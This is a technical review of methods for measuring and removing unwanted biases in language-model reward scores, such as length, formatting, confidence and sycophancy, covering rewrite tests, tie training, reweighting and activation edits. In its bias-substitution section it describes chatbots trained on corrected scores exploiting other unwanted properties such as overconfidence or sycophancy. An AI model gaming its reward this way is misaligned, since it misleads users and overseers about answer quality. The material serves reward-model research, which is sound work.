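Rewriters change more than they are instructed to. GPT-4o, the rewriter in the RATE experiments, corrected typing errors almost every time, whichever attribute it was told to change. If a reward model gives lower scores to texts with typing errors, these corrections raise the rewrite's score, and the basic test wrongly counts the increase as an effect of the attribute. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) treats ideal counterfactual texts as impossible to produce in practice and uses language-model rewrites as approximations.

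RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator) corrects for this by rewriting each text twice. The second rewrite switches the attribute back, and RATE compares the scores of the two rewrites instead of comparing a rewrite with the original. GPT-4o has corrected the typing errors in both rewrites, so the corrections no longer affect the difference in score.

Write $R$ for the score, $\text{Re}(y, 1)$ for text $y$ rewritten to have the attribute, and $\text{Re}(y, 0)$ for $y$ rewritten to lack it. For a text that originally has the attribute, the difference is

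$$\delta = R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y, 0), 1)) - R(\text{Re}(y, 0))$$

and for a text that originally lacks it,

$$\delta = R(\text{Re}(y, 1)) - R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y, 1), 0))$$

The RATE estimate is the average of $\delta$ over all the texts. The original text's score does not appear in either formula.

In an invented example, a formal tone adds 0.4 points to a letter's score, and letter A contains typing errors that lower its score by 1.0 point.

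| Letter | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, with typing errors | 1.0 (formal) | 1.6 (informal) | 2.0 (formal) |
| B, without errors | 1.2 (informal) | 1.6 (formal) | 1.2 (informal) |

Comparing the two originals suggests that formality lowers the score by 0.2. A single rewrite gives 1.0 − 1.6 = −0.6 for letter A and 1.6 − 1.2 = 0.4 for letter B, an average of −0.1. RATE gives the correct answer of 0.4 for both letters (2.0 − 1.6 for A and 1.6 − 1.2 for B).

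The size of the single-rewrite bias depends on which texts gain from the tidying. Let $p_1$ and $p_0$ be the shares of texts with and without the attribute, and $e_1$ and $e_0$ the average points each group gains from unrequested changes. Then

$$\text{single-rewrite estimate} = \text{true effect} + p_0 e_0 - p_1 e_1$$

In the example this is 0.4 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.1. If half the texts had the attribute and tidying helped both groups equally, the two errors would cancel and a single rewrite would be enough. The bias is therefore worst when one group is much messier than the other, for example when formal letters come from professionals and informal ones from a web forum.

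The correction can matter a great deal with real texts. Reber and colleagues print eight randomly chosen answers from a Reddit forum, rewritten to be longer or shorter, with scores from a reward model called ArmoRM. The single-rewrite differences average 0.019 in favour of the longer version, while the double-rewrite differences average 0.002. One original, a short answer about video games written mostly in lower case, scored 0.117. Its longer rewrite scored 0.155, but the rewrite that made it short again still scored 0.147, so most of the gain came from changes other than length. Eight texts are too few to estimate the effect of length, but they show that tidying can account for much of a single-rewrite difference.

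### Experiments with a known answer

To check the method, Reber and colleagues used attributes that should have no effect on the score. In one experiment, the attribute was whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typing errors only to reviews that started with a vowel, then scored everything with FsfairX, a reward model built on Llama 3. One review with errors in 30% of its words scored −7.6. Its first rewrite, which started with a consonant and had no errors, scored −5.6. The second rewrite started with a vowel again and also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives the opening vowel an effect of −2.0 points, while RATE compares the two rewrites and gives zero. As the researchers added more errors, the single-rewrite estimate and the simple comparison of originals moved further below zero, while RATE's estimate stayed close to zero.

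In the second experiment, the researchers replaced the reward model with a classifier that scores how positive a film review is. Length should have very little effect on this score. They varied the share of positive reviews that were long from half to all. This strongly affected the simple comparison's estimate of the effect of length, while the single-rewrite estimate stayed near zero but drifted downwards, and the RATE estimate stayed constant. In a third experiment, on 5,148 HelpSteer responses, the researchers made helpful responses increasingly likely to be complex. The estimated effect of helpfulness rose in the simple comparison but stayed nearly constant with one or two rewrites. In these two experiments, using one rewrite instead of none seems to matter more than adding a second.

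Reber and colleagues also applied RATE to several leading reward models. Compared with RATE, the simple comparison greatly overstated the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness, and understated the effect of sentiment. They suggest that much of the reported length bias may come from how it is measured. Their suggestion concerns length alone, whereas the richer versions in RM-Bench also differed in formatting and detail. One of the models was NCSOFT's attempt to remove several biases, including length bias, from FsfairX. Measured with RATE, its length bias fell less than it did under the simple comparison, and the model may have started to penalise complexity.

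The method is cheap. Both rewrites of 25,000 film reviews cost about $60.

### When the errors do not cancel

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. The first is that the rewriter's unrequested changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. For example, GPT-4o should be as likely to correct typos when it makes a letter formal as when it makes one informal. The second is that these changes add the same amount to the score whether or not the text has the attribute. The unrequested changes then add the same amount, on average, to the score of the first rewrite, which lacks the attribute, and the score of the second, which has it. Subtracting the first score from the second therefore leaves the effect of the attribute. The researchers present these assumptions as sufficient conditions, which show that the correction can work but not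 that it always will.

The first assumption is doubtful for many aspects of style. If making a paragraph more vivid adds about 40 words and making it plainer removes about 40, the two rewrites differ in length as well as vividness. RATE then counts the effect of the extra words as part of the effect of vividness.

The obvious diagnostics would miss this error. Reber and colleagues compare the scores of the originals with those of the second rewrites, because a shift between them reveals unrequested changes. But a paragraph that gains 40 words and then loses 40 returns to its original length, so this comparison would not detect the error. Varying the mix of texts, as in their experiments, would not detect it either, because the error is the same in every mix. A researcher has to measure the length of the rewrites and, ideally, have the rewriter keep to a fixed number of words.

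Rewriting a text in one direction can also produce more awkward wording than rewriting it in the other. GPT-4o rewrote a description of bouillabaisse to be more positive, then rewrote the result to be more negative. The negative version called the soup "a disappointing example" of a seafood dish and scored about half as high as the positive one. The reward model may penalize negative sentiment, or it may penalize an answer that recommends a dish and calls it disappointing. Likewise, a low score for an awkward dialect translation, like those Mire and colleagues used, may reflect the dialect or the awkwardness.

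The second assumption fails if, for example, typing errors lower the score more in a formal letter than in a chatty one. RATE compares only tidy versions, so it measures the effect of formality in tidy prose, which may differ from its effect in what people actually write.

*VoirDire* (2026), a paper on language-model judges, splits the effect of a rewrite into the intended change, accidental changes to the quality the judge should measure, other unintended changes, and noise. Checks on a rewrite should keep the accidental effects small compared with the intended one, though they don't have to remove them entirely. This is hard when the intended change is subtle, as it is in most questions about good prose.

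If rewrites by several models give the same result, it is less likely that one model's habits caused it. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) used models from three companies to rewrite each response twice, once to have the attribute and once to lack it. Agreement between the models would not rule out the extra words in the vivid paragraphs as the cause, since all three would probably add them.

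### What an effect or its absence means

A clear effect from rewrites that pass these checks shows that the attribute changes the score on texts like those tested, but it may not do so on other texts. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy tested seven kinds of formatting on Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. On 512 varied prompts, the model preferred only bold type. On 64 prompts asking for how-to guides, it also strongly preferred lists. An average effect near zero can therefore hide an effect on one kind of text, or opposite effects that cancel. Reber and colleagues found that removing an attribute from texts that have it can change the score by a different amount than adding it to texts that lack it.

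The attribute a researcher names may not be the one that affects the score most. For questions about events that never happened, the search by Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy flagged responses that quoted a named official without a citation. They then tested invented details in general, which raised the score by 2.52 on average. The preference for such quotations seems to have been part of a broader preference for invented details.

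A persuasive explanation of a score is often wrong. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had language models read pairs of responses and propose behaviours that might explain why one scored higher. It then tested each explanation by adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score. Only 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's explanations passed both tests, depending on the reward model. Smaller language models trained on the results of such tests did better, at 38% to 48%.

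Requiring both directions guards against rewriters that improve every text, since they would raise the score whether they add a behaviour or remove it. One pair is still weak evidence, because a behaviour with no effect can pass both tests by luck, and a poor rewrite can make a correct explanation fail.

A change in score after a rewrite can also be correct. For example, higher scores for lists are accurate if readers prefer lists just as strongly. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) therefore had people judge the same rewritten pairs that the reward models scored. The study used the RATE procedure to change five properties of chatbot responses and tested four Bradley-Terry reward models. For each property, three people judged each of 100 pairs.

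The reward models chose the version with list formatting 89.5% of the time, one of the largest effects. But they contradicted the human majority in only about 15% of these pairs. Vagueness and unnecessary jargon were much worse problems, because the models contradicted the majority in more than half of the pairs for each. The size of an effect alone would not have shown this difference.

Matching the overall human rate is not enough either. The reward models scored the flattering response higher about as often as people preferred it, but their rankings differed from people's choices on roughly 40% of the pairs, so the flattering responses they scored higher must often not have been the ones people preferred.

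Some preferences are easy to call errors. In their search, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy found that Skywork's model gave higher scores to responses to political questions when the words were separated by three spaces. In one batch, the extra spaces raised the score by an average of 0.41, while a Claude model used as a judge chose the triple-spaced version only 3% of the time.

### A classifier that sees only surface features

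Another check, which doesn't require changing one attribute at a time, is to train a simple classifier to predict the winner of each pair from surface features alone. If it does as well as the reward model, the reward model's accuracy is no evidence that it has learned anything deeper. The reward model may still not rely on surface features, since two methods can reach the same accuracy in different ways. If the reward model does much better, it must be using something else as well. The reward model's accuracy on the pairs the classifier gets wrong would show how well it does when surface features are misleading.

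*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used this check on a benchmark of 2,830 pairs of answers. For each question, Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer that addressed the particular user's needs and one that deliberately avoided them. To test whether the two kinds of answer also differed in style, the researchers trained one classifier on how often each answer used 150 function words, such as "the" and "of", and another on length, sentence length, number of sentences, variety of vocabulary and punctuation. Across three subject areas, the first classifier was right 61.4% to 65.0% of the time and the second 62.4% to 64.9%.

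Ma and colleagues conclude that style alone doesn't reliably reveal the right answer. But both classifiers beat the 50% expected by chance, so style contains some information about it. The reward models were not much better. In the researchers' paraphrasing test, six of them averaged between 59.5% and 68.0% on the original answers. The classifiers had the advantage of training on this benchmark, and each figure has a margin of error of about seven points because there are only about 150 to 215 test pairs per subject area. Still, the classifiers' ceiling of 65% is not very reassuring, because some reward models score below it.

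### Paraphrasing

Another check is to reword both texts in a pair while keeping their meaning, then see whether the reward model still scores the same one higher. Ma and colleagues had a Qwen model paraphrase every answer with different vocabulary and syntax. The accuracy of the six reward models changed by at most 2.1 percentage points, which the researchers take as evidence that the models respond to meaning.

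This is decent evidence, with two weaknesses. One Skywork model's accuracy on the original answers is 62.0% in the paraphrasing test but about 68.5% in the main results, a larger difference than any that paraphrasing caused. The evidence that paraphrasing removed the answers' stylistic fingerprints is also weak. The researchers infer this because the two answers in a pair shared fewer words afterwards, but sharing fewer words makes the answers more different, and a classifier exploits differences. Running the style classifiers again on the paraphrases would have been a better test.

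Reward models are not always this robust. *reWordBench* (2025) applied many kinds of transformation, including paraphrasing, to existing benchmark pairs and found large drops in accuracy. Under some of the more adversarial transformations, accuracy fell below chance.

If one model rewords two texts in its own style, the gap between their scores from a good style scorer should shrink considerably. Some of the gap might remain, because a paraphrase can preserve the order of ideas and the overall tone. If the gap stays the same, it probably came from something other than wording, such as the subject or the quality of the argument. A general preference model, by contrast, should mostly keep its preferences after the rewording, at least where the two responses differ in content. A drop in its accuracy would be a defect, unless the paraphraser had damaged the content.

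### Keeping the style and changing the content

The reverse check keeps the style fixed and varies the content. RM-Bench includes pairs of this kind, with the same presentation but different correctness. For a style scorer, the texts could be about different subjects. Combining both changes gives four texts, as in this example with invented scores:

| | Plain style | Polished style |
|---|---|---|
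| Car page | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Gallery page | 1.0 | 1.6 |

Polishing raises the score by 0.6 for both subjects, so the scorer responds to style. But changing the subject from cars to galleries raises it by 0.8, so the plain gallery page scores higher than the polished car page. This scorer could help someone choose between two drafts about cars, but it would rank a mixed collection by style poorly. If polishing had raised the score only for gallery pages, the scorer wouldn't be suitable for comparing drafts about cars either.

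Producing the texts is the difficult part. Popp and colleagues' results leave it unclear whether a language model can keep a writer's style when it changes the subject. If the style changes too, a difference between the rows no longer shows that the scorer responds to content. Human writers could produce more reliable sets of texts, but they would cost more.

### What no rewrite can separate

Some properties of a text can't change independently, however good the rewriter is. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, set out conditions for measuring the effect of one attribute by itself. One of these, called overlap, is

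$$0 < P(\text{attribute present} \mid \text{rest of the text}) < 1$$

It must be possible for the attribute to be present or absent, whatever the rest of the text is like. Bold type usually meets this condition, since almost any sentence can appear with or without it. An attribute fails the condition if the rest of the text completely determines it.

Clarity and good style are hard to change separately. If a rewriter replaces two names with "he" and leaves the reader unsure who did what, the paragraph becomes less clear, but most readers would also call it worse written. To change clarity alone, the rewriter would have to produce a confusing paragraph that is as well written as the clear one, and under many definitions of good writing no such paragraph exists. A scorer for clarity and a scorer for good style would both give the original a higher score, so the test cannot show which of the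 two a given scorer measures, even with more rewrites.

The more of the surrounding language a researcher tries to hold constant, the harder it is to find or write texts that still differ in the attribute, but holding less constant lets other differences affect the result. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael analyse this trade-off for statistical estimates from existing texts, and a strict rewriting instruction creates a similar one. For example, if the rewriter has to keep a paragraph's length, vocabulary, sentence structure and tone, it can hardly make the paragraph more elegant.

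One option is to measure the natural effect of an attribute, which includes the effects of whatever usually accompanies it. This may be enough for an editor who only wants to know whether a scorer prefers clearer drafts. Another option is to split style into narrower parts that can change separately. A rewriter can shorten sentences, replace rare words with common ones or remove metaphors, and a researcher can test each change with RATE. Clear prose can be plain or ornate, so a rewriter can also vary ornament while keeping the meaning easy to follow.

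## Removing an unwanted property from the score

Rewriting tests may show that a scorer adds points for length even though readers don't care about it. A developer can then change the training pairs, alter the trained network or adjust the finished scores. Changing the pairs requires retraining, which takes a lot of compute, while adjusting the scores takes almost none. Most of these corrections were designed to stop general preference models from scoring a well-presented wrong answer above a plain correct one, so developers of style scorers can't copy them unchanged.

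### Adding tied pairs

If the two texts in each training pair have the same length, any length bonus in their scores cancels, so training doesn't remove it. Penalising the bonus requires pairs of texts that differ in length and are labelled as ties. A tie has a soft label of 0.5, which pulls the two scores together.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* describes a method called Crome, which trains the reward model partly on ties. A language model first lists the properties that should make an answer good, such as accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites answers to improve or damage one of these properties at a time, and the better version wins each new pair. To make ties, the researchers pair two answers with a question unrelated to both. Neither answers the question, so the two should score the same, even if one is longer or neater. Developers don't have to list the unwanted properties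 in advance, which helps because they rarely know them all.

Crome raised the average RewardBench accuracy of a Bradley-Terry model built on Gemma-2-9B from 79.1% to 85.5%. RRM, an earlier method of adding pairs, reached 83.5%. Crome's lead came mostly from safety questions, where it scored 84.1% against RRM's 73.1%. It scored lower than RRM on difficult chat questions, 65.8% against 69.2%. Every version that included ties was more robust than one trained only on the improved and damaged answers.

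Ties based on unrelated questions would harm a style scorer. A polished cover letter is still polished when paired with an unrelated question, so the tie would train the network to ignore polish. A style scorer needs rewrites that improve or damage the style, and ties between texts that are equally well written but differ in length or subject. The researchers tried something similar for correctness. They rewrote the losing answer to match the winner's content, kept its original presentation, and labeled the two answers a tie. This version did best on reWordBench, the benchmark of reworded pairs. But matching two texts in polish is probably harder than matching them in facts, so human readers would have to check the ties.

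### Reweighting the existing pairs

A developer can also change how much each existing pair counts in training. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues reweighted 74,508 pairs from Skywork's 2024 training data to improve accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs, where the incorrect response has the richer presentation. They accepted lower accuracy on the easy pairs.

The method starts with a trained reward model and samples many slightly different versions of it that still fit the training data well. Suppose the versions with a lower loss on one training pair also tend to have a lower loss on the hard benchmark pairs. Giving that training pair more weight should then help on the hard pairs. The measure of this effect, called a susceptibility, is

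$$\chi = -\text{Cov}(\text{benchmark loss},\ \text{loss on the pair} - \text{average training loss})$$

where the covariance is taken over the sampled versions. A negative value means that extra weight on the pair should lower the benchmark loss. The researchers calculated this for every training pair and each of RM-Bench's three difficulty levels. They then solved for weights that should raise the loss on easy pairs and lower it on the others, and trained the model again. About 5% of pairs came out with negative weights, so the researchers swapped the winner and loser in those.

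Accuracy on hard pairs rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, while accuracy on easy pairs fell from 87.6% to 73.6%. Accuracy on normal pairs, where both responses have the same presentation, fell only from 70.6% to 69.1%. The new model recognised correct responses about as well as the old one but was much less sensitive to presentation. On hard chat pairs, accuracy rose from 29.9% to 65.9%, but on hard programming pairs it barely changed.

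The correction also lowered accuracy on some of RM-Bench's easy pairs, from 96.3% to 52.2%. These pairs involve requests that may sound unsafe but that a chatbot should answer. Wang and colleagues traced much of the drop to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal and the chosen one was at least twice as long. The method had reduced these pairs' average weight to 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs. When the researchers reset those weights to 1 and trained again, the drop shrank from 44 points to 13, and the improvement on hard pairs remained. An advantage of correcting the data is that researchers can find and fix side effects like this one.

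Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on an Nvidia B200 processor. The weights can be partly reused. They raised hard accuracy by 16.0 and 13.6 points on smaller and larger Gemma models, but by only 2.8 points on a Llama model. The main caveat is that the researchers used RM-Bench both to define the target and to measure the result. Accuracy fell by 1.4 points on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark that they consulted when choosing their settings. A developer of a style scorer would also need a benchmark in which length and good style conflict.

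### Fixing neurons at a constant value

Other corrections edit the trained network instead of the training data. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) uses 500 examples to measure how closely each neuron's activity correlates with each of five surface features: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold type, and overlap with the wording of the prompt. It then fixes the neurons with the strongest positive and negative correlations at their median activity, so they pass on the same value for every text. This changes less than 2% of all neurons.

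The correction had little effect on RM-Bench. Accuracy on hard pairs rose from 45.7% to 47.6% for a reward model called GRM, and fell from 49.8% to 49.0% for FsfairX. Shinoda and colleagues stress that their method avoids the usual loss of accuracy on easy pairs, but that is to be expected of a correction that hardly changes the scores. Results were more encouraging when they used the corrected models to label training data for a Llama chatbot. Its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 37.5% to 41.9% with GRM's labels and from 37.8% to 39.5% with FsfairX's.

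### Subtracting a direction

A network may also spread information about length over many neurons. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein and colleagues removed such information from the representation $h$ that the final layer receives. For length, they took correct mathematics solutions in a long and a short version, averaged the representations of each group, and subtracted one average from the other. Scaling the result to length 1 gives a direction $p$ that points from short towards long. The correction removes the part of the representation that lies along it:

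$$h_{\text{new}} = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

With $\alpha = 1$ the correction removes that part completely, and smaller values remove less. For example, if $h = (3, 4)$ and $p = (1, 0)$, full removal gives $(0, 4)$. To correct several properties, the researchers first make the properties' directions perpendicular, then subtract the part of $h$ along each one, without retraining the reward model.

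The method worked well for length. On RewardBench 2, it cut the rank correlation between score and length from 0.61 to 0.07 for DeBERTa, the older model that favours long text. It raised the correlation slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31, for Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the newer models that penalise verbose solutions. Since the correction works in both directions, it seems to remove the model's use of length rather than subtract points from long texts. It also reduced the penalty for hedging in all five models. Afterwards, the models preferred direct answers when they got the question right and hedged answers when they got it wrong. The method helped three of the five models with position bias, a tendency to favour an answer option because of its place in a list.

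These corrections cost little accuracy. The average on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% before, and 69.3% after the length correction or all the corrections together.

The method failed on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Fein and colleagues chose questions that each reward model could answer correctly, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models scored the user's wrong answer higher 24% to 63% of the time. Subtracting a direction for agreement reduced these errors but had drawbacks, such as less agreement with users who were right. The researchers also consider the preference for particular language models' writing too entangled with content to remove by subtracting a single direction.

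Removing too much can destroy useful information even when the method works. Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models preferred high stated confidence in correct answers and low stated confidence in wrong ones. Fully removing the confidence directions raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Removing them at half strength left the correlation for Skywork-Llama-8B unchanged.

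### Choosing the correction for each collection

Because the final layer weights the numbers in $h$ by $w$, subtracting a direction from $h$ has exactly the same effect as subtracting it from $w$:

$$w \cdot \big(h - (p \cdot h)\,p\big) = \big(w - (p \cdot w)\,p\big) \cdot h$$

*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) edits the weights directly. It prepares corrections for seven properties, including length, formatting, confidence and emoji, and chooses among them for each new collection of texts. For each property, it trains a small network to detect the property, using rewrites that change one property and natural differences between responses. Each correction uses the direction in which the representation varies with the detected property. Its strength is the value that changes the scores most while keeping the loss of accuracy on held-out pairs within a set limit.

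For a new collection of texts, the method ranks the properties by how strongly the scores vary with them and how much each correction would change the scores. This requires no preference labels, and a sample of 100 texts led to the same choice as the full collection in 89% of trials.

When the method could combine several corrections, average accuracy across five reward models rose from 52.5% to 60.8% on RM-Bench's hard pairs. It rose from 32.8% to 50.8% on arena pairs selected for a conflict over style, and from 67.0% to 73.9% on a benchmark of judging biases. Fine-tuning the same models with the RRM method produced smaller average gains on all three.

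The main results leave out RM-Bench's easy pairs, so they don't rule out overcorrection. A reward model that started to penalise good presentation would also improve on the hard pairs. The training experiments are more reassuring. A Qwen chatbot trained with the corrected scores averaged 285 words per answer, compared with 331 for one trained with the original scores, and a Claude model rated its answers slightly higher for quality, at 4.53 out of 10 compared with 4.29. With a Llama chatbot, the corrected scores also led to shorter answers, and the quality ratings were almost equal.

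### Adjusting the finished score

The simplest correction subtracts a fixed number of points per character. A more flexible one, locally weighted regression, fits a smooth curve that predicts a text's score from its length, then subtracts the prediction from the actual score. Both need only the scores and lengths of the texts. They resemble the style terms in arena rankings, but adjust the scores of individual texts rather than the ratings of chatbots.

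Shinoda and colleagues tested both on RM-Bench, so we can compare them with the neuron correction and with Wang and colleagues' reweighting. The last column gives the same rough estimate as before of how many standard deviations richer presentation moves the score gap.

| Reward model and correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Effect of presentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, uncorrected | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 0.67 |
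| Gemma 2 9B, reweighted pairs | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 0.23 |
| GRM, uncorrected | 86.7% | 71.5% | 45.7% | 0.61 |
| GRM, fixed neurons | 86.2% | 71.9% | 47.6% | 0.57 |
| GRM, points per character | 84.0% | 71.6% | 51.3% | 0.48 |
| GRM, regression on length | 69.5% | 70.2% | 67.0% | 0.04 |
| FsfairX, uncorrected | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 0.60 |
| FsfairX, fixed neurons | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% | 0.62 |
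| FsfairX, points per character | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 0.34 |
| FsfairX, regression on length | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | −0.30 |

Regression almost exactly removed GRM's preference for richer presentation. The same procedure turned FsfairX's preference into a penalty half as large, so FsfairX now did much better when the correct response was the plainer one. Its 59.6% on easy pairs shows that the correction went too far, even though its 80.1% on hard pairs looks like the best result in the table. Wang and colleagues saw the same problem when they reweighted training pairs by length alone. The penalty for verbose mathematics in newer reward models probably has a similar cause.

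An overall average hides this error. FsfairX scored 71.3% over all RM-Bench pairs both before and after the regression.

### Bias substitution

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) raise a broader objection in *Reward Bias Substitution*. Unwanted properties vary together, and most of them carry some information about quality. If a developer removes one from the score, a chatbot trained on that score may exploit another instead, even though the score depends on the second property just as it did before.

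The mathematics is simple when the score is a weighted sum of properties that follow a normal distribution. Training with a penalty for moving away from the original chatbot changes the average of each property by

$$\text{shift} = \frac{\Sigma c}{\beta}$$

Here $c$ lists the weight of each property in the score, $\Sigma$ contains the variances and covariances of the properties in the original chatbot's responses, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose length and confidence each have a weight of 1 and a variance of 1, and $\beta$ is 1. Suppose also that their correlation is −0.5, because caveats make cautious answers longer. Training then raises confidence by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the developer removes length from the score, training raises confidence by 1. If the correlation were +0.5, removing length would instead reduce the rise in confidence from 1.5 to 1.

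The outcome therefore depends on the chatbot as well as the score. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of texts can always tell the possible outcomes apart, even if it includes the true quality of every text. Their proof keeps the score, the correction and the test set the same and changes only the chatbot, which is enough to produce all four of these outcomes:

| Quality of the chatbot's new responses | Other unwanted properties stay the same | Other unwanted properties change |
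|---|---|---|
| Improves | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Gets worse | Overcorrection | Substitution |

They also trained a small Llama chatbot on scores from Skywork-Llama-8B, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, with four training runs for each penalty.

| | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
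| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on trivia questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

With the largest penalty, the chatbot gave shorter responses, became slightly more confident and got many more trivia questions wrong. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have concluded that the correction had worked.

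The experiment shows that a length penalty can do hidden damage, but it is weaker evidence that confidence replaced length. Stated confidence rose by only 0.04, and the researchers did not test whether the chatbot's training rewarded that rise. The penalty was a fixed amount, not an estimate of the model's length bias. Training without it added only 12 tokens, while the largest penalty left responses 22 tokens shorter than before training, so the result may partly reflect overcorrection. The researchers also used only one chatbot, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

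Lamparth and colleagues then tested locally weighted regression on five reward models. Over all prompts together, the average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But when they compared responses to the same prompt, all four newer models now favoured shorter responses on a set of general requests, and in three of them this preference was stronger than their original preference for longer ones. On school mathematics, the same four favoured longer responses more strongly than before.

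Prompt offsets could cause this. If prompts that call for long answers have high offsets, a curve fitted across all prompts includes those offsets in the effect of length. Subtracting the curve then penalises the longer of two responses to the same prompt. In the same test on general requests, subtracting a direction for length moved the within-prompt correlation towards zero for all five models.

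Length also varies with sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses by eight chatbots to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter on average, so penalising length could encourage sycophancy. The penalty didn't clearly do so in their training experiment.

They recommend several checks for anyone who claims to have removed a bias:

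- Use the corrected score to select or train on new responses, then measure their quality and any change in length, confidence and sycophancy.
- Repeat the test with chatbots from at least two different families.
- Report the spread of the scores before and after, because halving every score gap changes how strongly the score drives training without changing pairwise accuracy.
- If quality falls, try weaker versions of the correction. If one of them improves quality, the original was too strong. If none does, the correction has probably removed something useful.

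None of the 30 published works reviewed reports enough evidence to rule out substitution. Even a full set of checks covers only the properties that someone thought to measure.

How much this matters for a style score depends on how the score is used. A researcher ranking a fixed archive of essays can test the correction on those essays. An editor who generates 20 revisions and keeps the highest-scoring one is selecting for whatever raises the score, so the editor should check what the selected revisions have in common.

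### When the unwanted property is part of the style

A correction that protects correctness can remove what a style scorer is supposed to measure. Crome's tied pairs train a network to ignore differences in style. BiasReducer looks for the properties that most affect the scores, which in a good style scorer should include the style itself. Applied to a detector for ornate prose, it might well remove the effect of ornament, because the unlabelled texts don't show which influences are legitimate.

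Length is hard to remove from a plain-style score. Suppose plain style means familiar words, direct sentences and no padding. Padding makes a text longer and should lower its score. Instructions with eight steps are also longer than instructions with five, but the extra steps don't make the prose less plain.

In an invented example, three texts explain how to renew a passport. Version A explains five steps in 100 words, version B pads the same steps to 160 words, and version C explains eight steps in 160 words. Readers find A and C equally plain and prefer A to B by 0.8 points on the Bradley-Terry scale. The scorer matches these judgments, except that it wrongly subtracts 0.4 points from any text with 60 extra words.

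| Version | Plainness according to readers | Original score | After regression on length | After adding back 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: five steps, 100 words | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| B: same steps, padded to 160 words | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| C: eight steps, 160 words | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

If the collection contains equal numbers of texts like B and C, the longer texts average 0.7 and the shorter ones 1.5. Regression attributes the whole 0.8 difference to length and adds it back to every long text. This removes the scorer's error, but also half of the penalty B deserves. C now scores higher than A, which is also wrong. The score no longer correlates with length in this collection, so checking that correlation would not reveal these errors.

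The right correction adds back only 0.4. To find that number, the developer needs pairs like A and C, which differ in length but which readers consider equally plain. Adding such pairs to the training set as ties would train the model to score them equally, and adding pairs like A and B, with A as the winner, would preserve the penalty for padding. A rewriting test that tells the rewriter only to make a text longer wouldn't identify the right correction, because the rewriter could add either padding or steps.

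Whether the score needs correcting depends on the definition of plainness. If a newspaper's style guide counts brevity as part of plainness, the newspaper may want C to score lower than A, and the original score might need no correction. A developer who hasn't yet asked readers about pairs like A and C is better off leaving the score uncorrected and comparing only texts of similar length.
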